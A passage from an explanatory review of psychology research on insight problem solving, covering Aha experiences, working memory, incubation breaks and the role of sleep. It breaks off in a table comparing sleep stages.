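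Asking people to rate parts of a problem may also draw their attention to the parts that matter. Recording eye movements avoids this. The Chicago recordings of matchstick solvers showed successful students shifting their gaze to the plus sign in the last third of their time, but a third of a five-minute attempt is well over a minute, which is too long to tell a sudden change from a gradual one. Bilalić and colleagues divided each attempt into ten parts. Their puzzle was VI = VI + VI, which becomes true as the tautology VI = VI = VI, and 26 of 61 students in Klagenfurt solved it within five minutes. On average, the solvers looked at the plus sign more than the others did from about 60% of the way through. Independent judges examined the 26 solvers one by one and classed 54% as gradual and 27% as sudden, but could not place the rest.

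Students who had not solved the puzzle by then got a hint that they could also change the operators. Only two of them found the answer in the next 20 seconds. The hint changed where people looked almost at once, but they still had to search among the new moves, and some went back to the numbers. So in this puzzle, the change of view and the solution are separate events, sometimes minutes apart.

The feeling did reflect the timing to some extent. Solvers who turned to the plus sign earlier rated the solution as less sudden and less surprising, though the statistical evidence for suddenness was thin. Their ratings of pleasure and certainty were not linked to timing. According to Ohlsson's theory, a solution feels sudden if few steps remain after the change of representation. *What about False Insights?* (Danek and Wiley, 2017) tested this by showing 70 students video clips of magic tricks and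 asking how the magician did them. When students solved them, tricks that needed a single realisation scored 56 out of 100 for suddenness, and tricks that needed further steps scored 47. Both kinds took about the same time to solve.

Bilalić's team later questioned its own statistics. *Tracing Cognitive Processes in Insight Problem Solving* (Graf, Danek and colleagues, 2023) shows how analysis of variance, the standard method for such data, can make a sudden change look gradual. The method in effect fits a line or a simple curve through all ten periods, so a jump in the last period pulls up the estimates for the earlier ones. In the paper's example, solvers' attention to the plus sign jumped only at the very end, but the fitted curve began to rise at the 80% mark. Two methods that allow for abrupt changes placed the shift near 90%. The generalized additive model bases the shape of the curve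 on the data, and change point analysis estimates when a trend breaks.

The experimenters know exactly when they gave the hint, so they can use its timing to check these methods. The additive model placed the shift in attention before the hint, which is impossible. Change point analysis dated the shift correctly, but the analyst must decide beforehand how many breaks to look for, so the method is better at dating a jump than at showing that one occurred.

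The 2023 paper does not overturn the earlier result. It calls itself a re-analysis of the 2019 experiment, but also says it uses "another set of data where the jump is sudden", and its solution rate is 34% rather than 43%. It shows that a group analysis can miss a sudden change, but it does not affect the judges' verdicts that most individual solvers changed gradually. Even in the new data, people who solved the puzzle after the hint moved gradually towards the plus sign.

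### What people say as they solve

Nasvytis and Fan (2026), in *Leveraging Speech to Identify Signatures of Insight and Transfer in Problem Solving*, recorded 189 people thinking aloud as they worked on five matchstick puzzles. For some participants all five puzzles needed the same kind of move, and for others each needed a different kind. Participants had four minutes per puzzle and learned whether an answer was right, but were not told the solution if they failed. This removes a weakness of the original matchstick experiments, where many students improved after the experimenter had told them the answer.

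People who found the idea for themselves could use it again. With repeated puzzles, the estimated success rate rose from 32% on the first puzzle to 75% on the fifth, while with varied puzzles it stayed between 32% and 39%. After their first success, participants solved 84% of later puzzles in the repeated condition and 44% in the varied one. The gap between 84% and 44% somewhat exaggerates the benefit, because people whose puzzles were all of an easy kind were more likely to succeed early and would have done well afterwards anyway.

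People's speech also changed on the first puzzle they solved. Both groups talked for more of the time than on earlier puzzles and mentioned about two fewer candidate moves, although part of that drop may arise because a solved puzzle ends early. A classifier given only the content of their remarks distinguished the first success from earlier failures 64% of the time with repeated puzzles and 75% with varied ones, compared with 50% for guessing. After the first success, only people with repeated puzzles kept changing how they talked. They more often named the type of puzzle or said that it resembled an earlier one, but such remarks rose only from 0.3% to 2.1% of what they said.

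Nasvytis and Fan compared whole puzzles, so their results cannot show whether the change within a puzzle took a second or a minute. They also collected no Aha ratings, and speech, like a model's written chain of thought, is an incomplete record of thinking. Their strongest evidence is that people can use the new idea straight after solving a puzzle, and that some can put it into words.

### How often the feeling is right

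Solutions that come with an Aha experience are more often correct than other solutions. *Aha! Under Pressure* (Stuyck, Cleeremans and Van den Bussche, 2021) found this with word puzzles in which the solver looks for one word that goes with three others, such as "escape" for "artist", "hatch" and "route". It also cites 2016 work by Carola Salvi and colleagues that found the same across several types of problem.

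The Aha feeling looks less reliable in the study of magic tricks. Danek and Wiley collected 1,778 proposed solutions, of which 654 were correct and 1,124 wrong. After each one, the student rated the strength of the Aha experience from 0 to 100 without learning whether the solution was right. Correct solutions averaged 66.5 and wrong ones 52.3, but 417 of the wrong solutions, or 37%, were what psychologists call false insights, with ratings above the average for correct solutions.

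The raw counts matter more here than the averages. If about half of the correct solutions scored above their own average, there were roughly 330 strongly felt correct solutions and 417 strongly felt wrong ones. A student with a strong Aha experience would then have been right about 44% of the time, compared with 37% for all solutions. The exact figure depends on the spread of the ratings, but most strongly felt solutions were wrong unless nearly two thirds of the correct ones scored above average. The instructions contributed to this, because Danek and Wiley told students to type in any plausible idea even if they were unsure. On easier problems, or with people who guess less, a strong Aha experience would accompany a correct solution more often.

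A strong Aha experience was associated with pleasure, suddenness and certainty whether the solution was right or wrong. The link with certainty was partly due to the instructions, which described an Aha moment as one in which the solver feels fairly confident without checking. Students with correct solutions also tended to feel relief, while surprise was associated with the Aha experience only for wrong solutions. These differences are too small for solvers to use to tell whether a solution is right. False insights were present from the start of this research. According to Danek and Wiley, 52% of the wrong answers in Metcalfe's 1986 study followed flat warmth ratings, as did most of the right ones.

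A false insight can also be hard to give up. In *The Aha! experience is associated with a drop in the perceived difficulty*, participants compared their answers with the correct ones, and some insisted that a wrong answer was right. They had given those answers an average Aha rating of 3.29, compared with 2.44 for wrong answers that people admitted were wrong. This is a correlation, and a strong Aha experience may simply go with answers that look close to correct. But Stuyck and colleagues describe an experiment by Ruben Laukkonen and others in which people judged false statements to be truer when they came with an Aha experience.

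### Does insight need a special process?

Most psychologists agree that people solve routine problems by deliberate steps. The special-process view holds that restructuring happens largely outside conscious control, for instance when activation spreads between related memories, and that deliberate effort may interfere with it. The opposing view, often called business as usual, holds that people solve insight problems with the same conscious search and reasoning they use on other problems, and that a dead end simply gives them information for the next attempt. Representational change theory is usually classed as a special-process account, and Kaplan and Simon's search for a new representation as a business-as-usual one.

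One way to test whether insight is ordinary reasoning is to look at working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it. If it is, people with more working memory should solve more insight problems. If insight depends on processes outside conscious control, working memory should matter little, or even do harm by helping people persist with a bad plan. Marci DeCaro and colleagues reported such harm in 2016. Chuderski and Jastrzębski (2017) responded in *Working Memory Facilitates Insight Instead of Hindering It* with experiments that suggested the opposite.

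DeCaro, Van Stockum and Wieth (2017) reply in *The Relationship Between Working Memory and Insight Depends on Moderators* that this was not an exact replication. They say the other team kept participants who might already have known the problems, mixed several kinds of insight problem in one session, which can prompt flexible thinking, and used unvalidated memory tests. They also speculate that the Polish participants were more often bilingual, but acknowledge that they have no data on this.

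They propose that working memory has different effects at different stages. It helps people understand a complicated problem or test many possible solutions, but it hurts when it lets them pursue elaborate strategies on a problem with a simple answer. They point to studies in which people solved more insight problems after moderate drinking or at their worst time of day. The proposal could reconcile the conflicting results, but a theory in which working memory can help, hurt or have no effect is easy to fit to any outcome unless researchers say in advance what each stage of a problem demands.

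A later, larger study, *Much Ado About Aha!* (Chuderski and Jastrzębski, 2018), gave 318 adults 40 insight problems, 13 working memory tasks and four reasoning tests. Working memory predicted 51.8% of the variation in insight performance (a correlation of about 0.72). Insight performance and reasoning ability shared 84.6% of their variation, and working memory accounted for nearly all of that link. The relation was the same for problems that people solved with and without reported insight.

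Some of the relation between working memory and solving insight problems could exist even if restructuring were a special process, because a solver also uses working memory to understand the problem, search the first representation and then search the new one. It is harder to explain on the special-process view why the relation was equally strong for solutions with and without reported insight. If the feeling of insight marked a process that needs no working memory, the relation should have been weaker where people reported it.

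In an experiment by Stuyck and colleagues, 105 students solved word puzzles while remembering no digits, two digits or four, and said after each solution whether it had come by insight. As the load grew, solutions without insight became rarer and slower, while insight solutions hardly changed. Solvers may call an answer insight after the fact because it came quickly, which could by itself explain why the times for insight solutions stayed steady, but not why the other solutions became rarer. However, a 2012 experiment by Carsten De Dreu and colleagues found that people solved fewer insight problems as the load increased. Stuyck and colleagues answer that people sometimes solve classic insight problems step by step, so a fall in solutions on those problems need not mean a fall in insight. Their own puzzles, limited to 25 seconds each, are so short that solvers have little to hold in mind,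 and the result may not carry over to problems like the nine-dot problem.

Another test is to make people talk while they work, which might disrupt a process they cannot report. Macchi, Poli and Caravona (2025), in *Dissociable Effects of Verbalization on Solving Insight and Non-Insight Problems*, gave each of 120 students in Milan one of two problems. In the insight problem, five lines form a deer looking to the right, and the solver has to move one line so that the deer looks another way. The other problem was a sum in which letters stand for digits. Half the students worked in silence, and the other half had to explain aloud what they were doing, with a reminder whenever they fell silent for 15 seconds.

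| | Silent | Thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|
| Deer problem (insight) | 57% solved | 13% solved |
| Letter sum (non-insight) | 30% solved | 80% solved |

Macchi and colleagues conclude that insight depends on unconscious thought. They differ from the usual special-process view by arguing that this thought is analytic and uses up mental resources, which would explain why a demanding commentary disrupts it.

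The effects are large, but there was only one problem of each kind, and the problems differ in more than insight. The deer is a picture, while the letter sum is a chain of inferences that is easy to say aloud. Macchi and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Gilhooly and two others that separated these factors, using 32 problems that included verbal and spatial examples of both insight and non-insight problems. Thinking aloud did some harm on spatial problems and helped a little on verbal ones, and whether the problem required insight made no significant difference. Other experiments had conflicting results. Jonathan Schooler and colleagues found in 1993 that putting thoughts into words impaired performance only on insight problems, while Jessica Fleck and Robert Weisberg found no harm in 2013. The deer result may therefore have more to do with describing pictures in words than with insight. Nasvytis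 and Fan had no silent group, so we can't tell from their recordings whether talking made the matchstick puzzles harder.

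## What a break from a problem does

The dispute over whether insight needs a process outside awareness also applies to breaks. Poincaré believed that his mind went on combining ideas after he had put a problem down, and many people would still explain a solution that comes to them in the shower this way. Psychologists have proposed simpler explanations that don't require the mind to keep working on the problem unconsciously. A bad idea may fade during the break, a useful clue may turn up, a tired solver may recover, or the solver may return to the problem in different surroundings.

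### How large the effect is

Dodds, Ward and Smith, in *Review of Experimental Research on Incubation*, compare incubation to ESP and alien abductions, as something that people often report but scientists still have to check. Kaplan and Davidson (1989), in *Hatching a Theory of Incubation Effects*, found 17 early experiments. Eleven showed an advantage over continuous work in at least some conditions, and four used a different definition of incubation. The other two were evidence against incubation, though in one of them the control group kept working during the 25 minutes that the other participants spent on a break. Silveira could not reproduce an effect that Fulgosi and Guilford had reported in 1968, and Robert Olton later could not reproduce Silveira's results.

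Meta-analysis, which statistically pools many experiments, gives a steadier answer. *Does incubation enhance problem solving?* (Sio and Ormerod, 2009) pooled 117 studies and found an average benefit of 0.32 standard deviations. Liu and colleagues' estimate of 0.39 comes from 195 effect sizes in 52 studies, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.53.

To turn such a figure into solution rates, suppose that people's closeness to a solution follows a bell curve and that everyone above some threshold solves the problem. A benefit of $d$ standard deviations moves the whole curve towards the solution. If a share $p$ of people solve the problem in unbroken work, the share who solve it with a break is

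$$p_{\text{break}} = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) + d\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$.

| Solved without a break | With a break, $d$ = 0.25 | With a break, $d$ = 0.39 | With a break, $d$ = 0.53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 19% | 23% |
| 30% | 39% | 45% | 50% |
| 50% | 60% | 65% | 70% |

With a break of average effect, about 45% of people solve a problem that 30% would solve in one sitting.

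The gain is probably smaller for insight problems. Much of the average comes from divergent thinking tasks, such as listing as many uses for a brick as possible. Sio and Ormerod's average for those tasks was 0.65, so the other tasks in their analysis, including the insight problems, must average less than 0.32. If the effect for an insight problem were 0.2, a break would raise a 30% solution rate to only 37%. An experimenter would need about 700 people in each group to detect this difference four times out of five, which partly explains why small experiments on insight problems contradicted each other.

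Both averages may also be too high, because journals are less likely to publish an experiment that finds no effect. Kaplan and Davidson suspected this in 1989, noting that Olton had cited two further failures to find an effect that, as far as they knew, had never been published.

### When breaks help more

In Sio and Ormerod's analysis, people who worked on a problem longer before a break tended to benefit more from it. Silveira's necklace experiment is consistent with this. According to Kaplan and Davidson, Silveira interrupted some people 3 minutes after they had understood the problem and others after 13, and sent them away for either half an hour or three and a half hours. Only the people who were interrupted after 13 minutes and took the longer break did better than those who worked straight through.

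The best length for a break seems to depend on the task. In a 1968 experiment, Fulgosi and Guilford asked people to list the consequences of an imaginary event, such as everyone losing the ability to read and write. Participants worked for four minutes in all. A 20-minute break in the middle produced more ideas than a 10-minute break or none, and in a later experiment a 30-minute break did better than an hour. Half of the people who took a break in the 1968 experiment knew they would return to the task. This made no difference, so they probably had not gained by planning answers during the break.

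Kaplan and Davidson noticed that in experiments where a break alone helped, it lasted 3 to 16 times as long as the preparation. Shorter breaks helped only when combined with something else, such as a hint. This pattern is based on five experiments with very different tasks, so it is a rule of thumb at best.

The evidence on filler tasks is less consistent. Sio and Ormerod found that demanding fillers reduced the benefit of a break, and that on verbal insight problems a light task helped more than rest. In later experiments, Liu and colleagues found that the mental load of the filler made no difference. They also found that cues mattered, and that misleading cues had a different effect from helpful or irrelevant ones. They take this as a sign that breaks loosen rigid thinking, but they describe the effect for misleading cues as "stronger and more negative", which leaves its direction unclear.

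### Letting a bad idea fade

Robert Woodworth proposed in 1938 that a break helps by letting the solver forget, and Herbert Simon developed the idea in 1966. In Simon's version, the solver forgets the details of the failed attempts but keeps some of what they learned from them, so they return with a clearer view of the problem and more knowledge of it than they had at first.

If breaks help by letting people forget, they should help only people who have something misleading to forget. A large online experiment tested this with 12 problems, some of them anagrams and others remote associates problems, in which people look for one word that goes with three others. The experimenters fixed the total working time and varied only how it was divided. Breaks helped when people received misleading clues with the problems, but without clues, none of the breaks helped with either kind of problem.

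The lack of an incubation effect on the problems without clues is the most informative null result in the literature. The experiment had many more participants than earlier ones, and if rest or unconscious work were enough to produce the effect, it should have appeared on these problems too. The result does not rule out an effect too small to detect, or one on problems that take longer than an anagram.

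People who keep working on a word puzzle tend to come up with the same wrong words, and each repetition makes other words harder to find. A break interrupts this. Many matchstick solvers got unstuck without a break, but a general rule was holding them back, not particular words. This difference also limits what the online experiment can prove. Its participants had seen the misleading clues only minutes earlier, whereas students have believed for years that they may not change a number in an equation, and a short break won't make them forget it.

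People also differ in how well they suppress unwanted memories. Recalling some items from a list makes related items harder to recall, and this effect is stronger in some people than in others. *Escaping mental fixation* cites research in which people with a stronger effect were better at overcoming fixation on remote associates problems. This supports the view that these problems are hard in large part because wrong answers compete with the right one.

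### Returning in a different context

Forgetting may depend on surroundings as well as time. People remember things better in the place where they learned them, so seeing the desk where they got stuck could bring back the ideas that failed. Smith and Beda (2019), in *Old Problems in New Contexts*, tested this by giving participants wrong ideas and pairing each set with a picture.

The 146 students first memorised 24 sets of three words, each printed over a photograph of a place such as an airport or a restaurant. They then practised recalling the words from the photographs in three further rounds. The words were chosen to mislead them on later problems. For example, one problem asked for a word that goes with "luck", "belly" and "pie". The answer is "pot", but the students had learned "fortune", "fat" and "chart", which each go with one of the three words but together don't lead to the answer.

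Each problem then appeared for five seconds over the photograph that went with its traps. The students solved 42%, compared with 60% in published norms for the same problems. They got another five seconds on each problem, either immediately or after about two minutes of other problems. This time the problem appeared over either the same photograph or one they had never seen.

After the delay, students solved more of the problems they had failed to solve before, and they did better with a new photograph than with the old one. When they tried again immediately, changing the photograph made no significant difference. The pattern was the same in a replication with 120 other students and a delay of nearly three minutes.

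The advantage of a new photograph after the delay was small, about 0.2 standard deviations in each experiment, but it is useful evidence because it isolates one cause. The delay was the same for both groups of problems, so unconscious work and rest had the same chance to help with both, and a picture of an unfamiliar street contains no hint. Smith and Beda accept that there may be other causes too.

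The delay helped much more than the photograph did. Smith and Beda explain this by context too, arguing that a few minutes' wait puts the solver in a new "temporal context", meaning the set of events around a moment that can help bring back memories of it. Ordinary forgetting would produce the same improvement, and their design does not separate the two explanations. They also predicted that a new photograph would help more after a delay than immediately, but this effect was only just significant, and only when they combined the data from both experiments.

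A change of context can add something useful as well as remove something harmful. In *Incubation in Problem Solving as a Context Effect*, Seabrook and Dienes gave 60 students at Warwick University 36 anagrams, such as OKMNEY. A third of the answers were animals, a third were fruit or vegetables, and the rest were neither. Before each of two sessions, the students spent seven minutes on a word search, with animals hidden in one and fruit and vegetables in the other. None of the hidden words was the answer to an anagram. To stop the students from using the word searches deliberately, a different experimenter ran them and presented them as a separate study.

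Students attempted some anagrams in both sessions and others only in the second. In 15 seconds, they solved half of the previously failed anagrams that matched the new word search, but only 19% of those that matched the old one and 15% of the unrelated ones. On the control anagrams, which they worked on without a break, they solved 30%, 21% and 19%, respectively, in the corresponding 15 seconds. Nearly all the gain therefore came from anagrams that students first tried in an unhelpful context and then in a helpful one.

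These raw figures overstate the benefit of the break because students got faster with practice. By the second session, they solved the easy control anagrams in the first 15 seconds and had mostly hard ones left. After allowing for practice, Seabrook and Dienes estimated that the break raised the solution rate by 13 percentage points for anagrams of animals, fruit and vegetables. For anagrams unrelated to the new context, the estimate was a drop of five points, which was not significantly different from zero, so the seven-minute break alone had no detectable benefit.

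Seabrook and Dienes conclude that incubation may be no more than the benefit of trying a problem in two contexts. The second context need not be better than the first, because the benefit comes from having two chances to be in a state of mind that suits the problem.

### Clues that turn up by chance

In the story of Archimedes, the rising bath water showed him how to measure the volume of the king's crown. Colleen Seifert and colleagues proposed in 1995 that getting stuck on a problem prepares people to notice such chance clues. In their theory, called opportunistic assimilation, an impasse leaves the problem marked in long-term memory as an open question, and the solver then notices relevant things they would otherwise have missed.

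Clues can help. Norman Maier showed this in 1931 with a problem in which two strings hang from the ceiling and the solver has to set one swinging like a pendulum. More people found the answer after Maier pretended to brush past a string by accident, though they did not connect this with their solution. It is harder to tell whether having an unsolved problem makes people better at picking up clues by themselves.

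The best direct test had discouraging results. As Seabrook and Dienes recount, Dodds, Smith and Ward (2002) showed people words during a break. Some were solutions to problems the participants had failed to solve, and others were related in meaning to those solutions. The researchers told half of the participants to use the words as clues. Only people who deliberately used the solution words benefited.

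That fits badly with Maier's strings and with the anagram experiment, where students had no idea that the word searches mattered. In 1997, Boicho Kokinov and colleagues found that a diagram helped people most when it belonged to a different problem, one they had not been asked to solve. People who were given the same diagram as a hint and told to use it did worse than people who had no hint. Seabrook and Dienes speculate that a single general idea, such as a category or the shape of a diagram, can influence a solver unnoticed, whereas clues to many separate problems need attention.

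### Work that continues during the break

Some apparent cases of unconscious work may be conscious work that the person has forgotten. Kaplan and Davidson quote a scientist named Teeple, who had what felt like a revelation while reading a detective story in a railway sleeping car, then realised he had been looking at the same page for about 45 minutes. Kaplan and Davidson think that a person who concentrates intensely can replace each intermediate step with the next so quickly that none reaches long-term memory, which leaves them with an answer and no idea where it came from.

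A subtler possibility is spreading activation, in which thinking of one idea makes related ideas easier to reach in memory. In 1987 Ilan Yaniv and David Meyer asked people to name rare words from their definitions. When people could not produce a word but felt they knew it, they were later quicker to recognise it among strings of letters. The failed search had apparently left the word partly active. This could help a solver, though recognising a word faster is not the same as solving a problem with it.

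The best test of unconscious work is a break before conscious work begins. Ap Dijksterhuis and Loran Nordgren reported in 2006 that people who read a problem and were then distracted made better decisions and had more creative ideas. Forgetting cannot easily explain this result. But the result concerns making decisions and coming up with ideas, so it provides little evidence about problems with one hidden answer.

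Other researchers have studied whether people work on the problem when their minds wander from the filler task to their own thoughts. Baird and colleagues (2012), in *Inspired by distraction*, asked people twice for unusual uses of everyday objects. Between the two rounds, one group did an undemanding task that leaves room for the mind to wander, one did a demanding task, one sat quietly and one had no break. Only the group with the undemanding task improved.

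Later results have mostly been less encouraging. *The Role of Mind Wandering During Incubation in Divergent and Convergent Creative Thinking* (Du, Gordon and Tolmie, 2025) describes two experiments, from 2021 and 2024, that used a similar easy task and found no benefit. In 2016 Bridget Smeekens and Michael Kane varied how hard the filler task was and interrupted people during breaks to ask what they were thinking about. People whose minds wandered more did not have better ideas afterwards in any of the conditions. An earlier study by Smeekens also found no link between mind wandering and performance on the eight-coin problem.

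Some evidence suggests that mind wandering during a break helps people solve problems. In one experiment, participants reduced strings of digits step by step, without knowing that the last answer in each string always matched the second. Those who discovered this shortcut after a break had reported more mind wandering during it. But Teng and Lien (2022), in *Propensity or diversity?*, point out that these participants had also rated themselves as more creative, which could explain the difference. In another experiment, mind wandering was linked to later success only when the filler task kept showing people the puzzles they had failed, so those whose minds wandered may simply have spent longer working on the puzzles. On tasks that ask for many ideas, Teng and Lien found support for mind wandering in only three of six studies.

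Du and colleagues tested 85 people in China, who did a filler task for about 15 minutes during a break. Mind wandering had no significant effect on how many unusual uses people listed or how original these were. On remote associates problems, people who noticed their minds wandering did better on easy puzzles they had seen before, while those whose minds wandered without their noticing did worse on new puzzles of moderate difficulty. Everyone had a break, so the experiment cannot show how much the break helped. The significant results might also be due to chance, because the study compared several types of puzzle and two types of mind wandering.

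Gable and colleagues (2019) found that, in everyday life, ideas that came during mind wandering were more likely than ideas that came during work to involve overcoming an impasse and to feel like an Aha experience. However, people tend to stop work when they are stuck, so they would report overcoming more impasses away from work even if mind wandering didn't help. Mind wandering during the creative task itself seems to make people produce fewer and less original ideas (Palhares, Branco and Gonçalves, 2026).

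### A model in which the work continues

Sébastien Hélie and Ron Sun built the most detailed computer model of unconscious work, which they published in 2010. It assumes that people apply two kinds of knowledge to a problem at the same time. Explicit knowledge consists of rules that a person can state, and implicit knowledge consists of associations that they cannot. The model runs both, combines the results and gives each candidate answer $i$ an activation $y_i$. It then turns these activations into probabilities:

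$$P(i) = \frac{e^{y_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{y_j/\alpha}}$$

The number $\alpha$ controls how random the choice is. The model's confidence is the probability of the leading candidate. If this probability passes a threshold, the model gives an answer. Otherwise, it feeds the combined result back in and runs another round. Hélie and Sun assume that explicit processing needs attention and stops when a person turns to something else, while implicit processing needs little attention and continues. An incubation period is therefore a series of extra rounds of implicit processing alone.

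An example with invented numbers shows how slow work can produce a sudden answer. Suppose a misleading idea has an activation of 1.0, the right idea has 0.8, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The probabilities are 60% and 40%, so with a threshold of 70% the model gives no answer. If the associations gradually strengthen the right idea, the model still gives no answer until that idea's activation reaches about 1.42 and its probability passes 70%.

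Hélie and Sun used the model to reproduce findings on insight problems, the results of Yaniv and Meyer's word experiment, and those of an experiment in which people recalled more pictures after a break. This shows that associations that continue during a break would be enough to cause an incubation effect, but the assumption that they continue is built into the model.

The formula also shows why the debate has been hard to settle. The probabilities depend only on the differences between activations. In the example, the right idea is just as likely to come to mind if it stays at 0.8 and the misleading idea fades to about 0.38. Unconscious work and forgetting can therefore produce the same sudden answer after the same delay, so an experimenter has to vary something other than time to tell them apart.

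### Simple recovery

Hermann von Helmholtz, one of the first scientists to describe incubation, attributed it to rest. Poincaré considered that explanation but thought unconscious work was more likely. Rest must help someone who has struggled with a proof until midnight, and it may explain many famous anecdotes. Ordinary luck may explain many of them too, since a bad day followed by a good one looks like incubation.

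Recovery from fatigue does not explain the laboratory results well. If it did, sitting quietly should be the best break, but Baird and colleagues found no benefit from it, and Sio and Ormerod found that a light task helped more than rest on verbal insight problems. Students in Smith and Beda's experiments did not rest at all during the delay. They solved more than twenty other puzzles of the same kind, at five seconds each, and still did better when they returned to the old ones.

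### What has to happen between the two attempts

Unconscious work and spreading activation need processing during the break. Chance clues need new information from outside and a solver who can connect it to the problem. Forgetting and a change of context need no work on the problem. The solver only has to forget whatever was misleading them, or be in surroundings that don't bring it back to mind.

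On problems with one hidden answer, there is stronger evidence that breaks help by removing the influence of misleading clues. In the online experiment, breaks helped only when there was a misleading clue, and Smith and Beda got a further gain just by changing the picture. In the anagram experiment, waiting without a second context had no benefit, and the second context itself may also have helped.

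Removal is a weaker explanation for tasks that ask for many ideas, where the average benefit of a break is largest. Someone listing uses for a brick has no single wrong answer to forget. They may still be stuck on one type of use, such as building things, and a break could free them from it. But if the reported benefits of a break before any work has begun hold up, they would need another explanation. Sio and Ormerod interpret their results as a sign of more than one type of incubation effect, depending on the problem.

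The benefit of longer preparation fits both accounts, because a longer first attempt gives people more fixation to lose and more material for unconscious work. An experiment could separate the accounts by varying how misleading the first attempt is while keeping its length the same. If breaks help by removing fixation, their benefit should grow with the strength of the misleading idea and disappear when there is none.

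## What sleep adds to a break

People may keep thinking about a problem during a waking break, and although they seldom do so on purpose while asleep, their brains are still active. *Targeted Memory Reactivation During Sleep Improves Next-Day Problem Solving* (Sanders, Osburn and colleagues, 2019) describes findings that neurons that fire while a rat learns a maze fire again in similar patterns while it sleeps. People who learn a route by day also reactivate the same parts of the hippocampus at night. The hippocampus holds new memories for a time, and *Insights into sleep's role for insight* (Verleger, Rose and colleagues, 2013) adopts the account that this replay gradually passes them to the cortex for long-term storage.

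If the mind works on unsolved problems unconsciously, it should do so during sleep. But sleep also brings rest and hours of forgetting, so a better score the next morning does not prove that it did.

### A rule hidden in strings of digits

The best-known experiment is by Wagner, Gais and colleagues (2004), in *Sleep inspires insight*. Participants saw strings of eight digits, each a 1, a 4 or a 9. They combined the first two digits, combined the result with the third, and so on to the end. Two equal digits give the same digit, and two different ones give the remaining digit, so 1 and 4 give 9. The string 1 1 4 4 9 4 9 4 produces these seven results, the last of which is the answer:

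1, 9, 1, 4, 4, 1, 9

The experimenters built every string so that the last three results mirror the three before them. The second result is therefore always the answer, and anyone who notices can stop after two steps. People who found this shortcut cut their time per string from 8.7 seconds to 2.4.

Sixty-six people practised on 90 strings and came back eight hours later for up to 300 more. In between, 22 slept through the night, 22 stayed awake all night, and 22 spent an ordinary day awake. Thirteen of the sleepers (59%) found the rule, compared with five people (23%) in each of the other groups.

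To check whether sleep had simply made people sharper in the morning, the team tested 40 others who did all their strings in one session, after either a night's sleep or a day awake. In both groups, 25% found the rule, so sleep helped only people who had already practised. None of the participants in the main experiment reported relevant thoughts or dreams during the eight hours. After waking, the sleepers who found the rule needed, on average, four and a half more blocks of 30 strings to do so.

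Nobody in this experiment had to reach an impasse, because the slow method always works. The task therefore measures whether people notice a regularity, not whether they can escape a misleading first reading. The experiment also had only 22 sleepers, so the data are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 39% to 77%.

Later results with the same task have been weaker. When Verleger and colleagues, who include members of the original team, let people sleep for only three hours between sessions, 31% found the rule after sleeping in the first half of the night and 19% after sleeping in the second half. They blame the stress of being woken at night. In *Overnight exposure to pink noise could jeopardize sleep-dependent insight and pattern detection*, four people (18%) found the rule after a quiet night and nobody did after staying awake, a difference that could easily be chance. Schönauer,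 Brodt and colleagues (2018) report in *Sleep Does Not Promote Solving Classical Insight Problems and Magic Tricks* that a 2017 replication found the benefit in young people but not in older ones. They also note that neither the original experiment nor the follow-ups they discuss reported precautions against experimenters unwittingly influencing participants.

The half-night experiment offers a clue about what sleep might do. Some people pressed the predictable keys faster before they slept, though they could not state the rule. They were more likely to become aware of it after sleep if they had slept in the first half of the night, which contains most of the deep, slow-wave sleep. However, just as many people found the rule without having sped up beforehand.

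### Problems that make people stuck

Schönauer and colleagues used problems that do require a change of representation. Their 77 participants tried a matchstick equation, the nine-dot problem, the eight-coin problem and ten magic tricks. Some then spent a three-hour break asleep or awake before trying again. Others slept or stayed awake first, then made both attempts back to back. Participants received instructions only on a screen, on paper or from a recording, so experimenters could not hint at the solutions.

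Neither sleep nor the break helped. The four groups solved between 19% and 22% of the magic tricks they had failed to solve the first time. On the matchstick equation, 67% of those who slept during the break succeeded on the second attempt, compared with 91% of those who stayed awake. This difference was not significant, and only about ten people in each group had not already solved the equation.

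Schönauer and colleagues' experiment would probably have detected an effect as large as the one in the digit experiment, which was about one standard deviation using the same bell-curve conversion as for waking breaks, but probably not a small one. They calculate that detecting an effect that explains 1% of the variation would take more than 750 people. The average incubation effect of 0.32 standard deviations explains only about 2.5%, so their experiment could have missed that too. People also had just one minute at first for each classical problem, which may have been too little time to get properly stuck.

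In the same year, *Incubation, not sleep, aids problem-solving*, by Svenja Brodt and several of the same researchers, reported no advantage of sleep over a waking break. Both experiments gave people ten or more problems. *Creative problem-solving after experimentally provoking dreams of unsolved puzzles during REM sleep* (Konkoly, Morris and colleagues, 2026) suggests that so many problems may interfere with one another, leaving none with enough processing. Schönauer and colleagues doubt this because sleep has helped in some other experiments with many word puzzles.

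Experiments with a single problem have not settled whether sleep adds to a break. *After Being Challenged by a Video Game Problem, Sleep Increases the Chance* found that naps helped people get past a video-game level they had been stuck on, but Schönauer and colleagues object that the paper does not show how the groups compared before the nap. *Ill-Defined Problem Solving Does Not Benefit From Daytime Napping* found no gain in the quality or originality of people's solutions to an open-ended problem.

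### Which stage of sleep

Sleep has several stages: N1, the drowsy first minutes; N2, which is deeper; slow-wave sleep, the deepest; and REM sleep, named after its rapid eye movements, when people often have vivid dreams. If only one stage helps, studies that mix them would give inconsistent results.

In 2021 Célia Lacaux and colleagues gave people the digit task with a short nap in the middle. Participants who reached N1 but went no deeper did far better than the others. In *N2 sleep promotes the occurrence of 'aha' moments* (2025), Löwe, Petzka and colleagues tried to confirm this with another task and preregistered their predictions.

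Ninety people watched clouds of moving dots and learned by trial and error which of two keys to press. At first only the direction of movement mattered, and on the hardest trials so few dots moved together that people were nearly guessing. After 350 trials, the colour of the dots also began to predict the right key, but participants weren't told. Those who noticed went from near-guessing to near-perfect scores on the hard trials, often abruptly. Fifty trials after the change, participants had 20 minutes to nap in an armchair while holding a plastic cup, which would fall and wake them if they slept too deeply. Löwe and colleagues excluded 15 people who had noticed the colour rule before the nap and 7 with poor brain recordings.

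| Deepest stage reached | Found the rule, digit task (Lacaux's team) | Found the rule, dot task (Löwe and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Awake | 30% | 56% |
| N1 | 83% | 64% |
| N2 | 14% | 86% |

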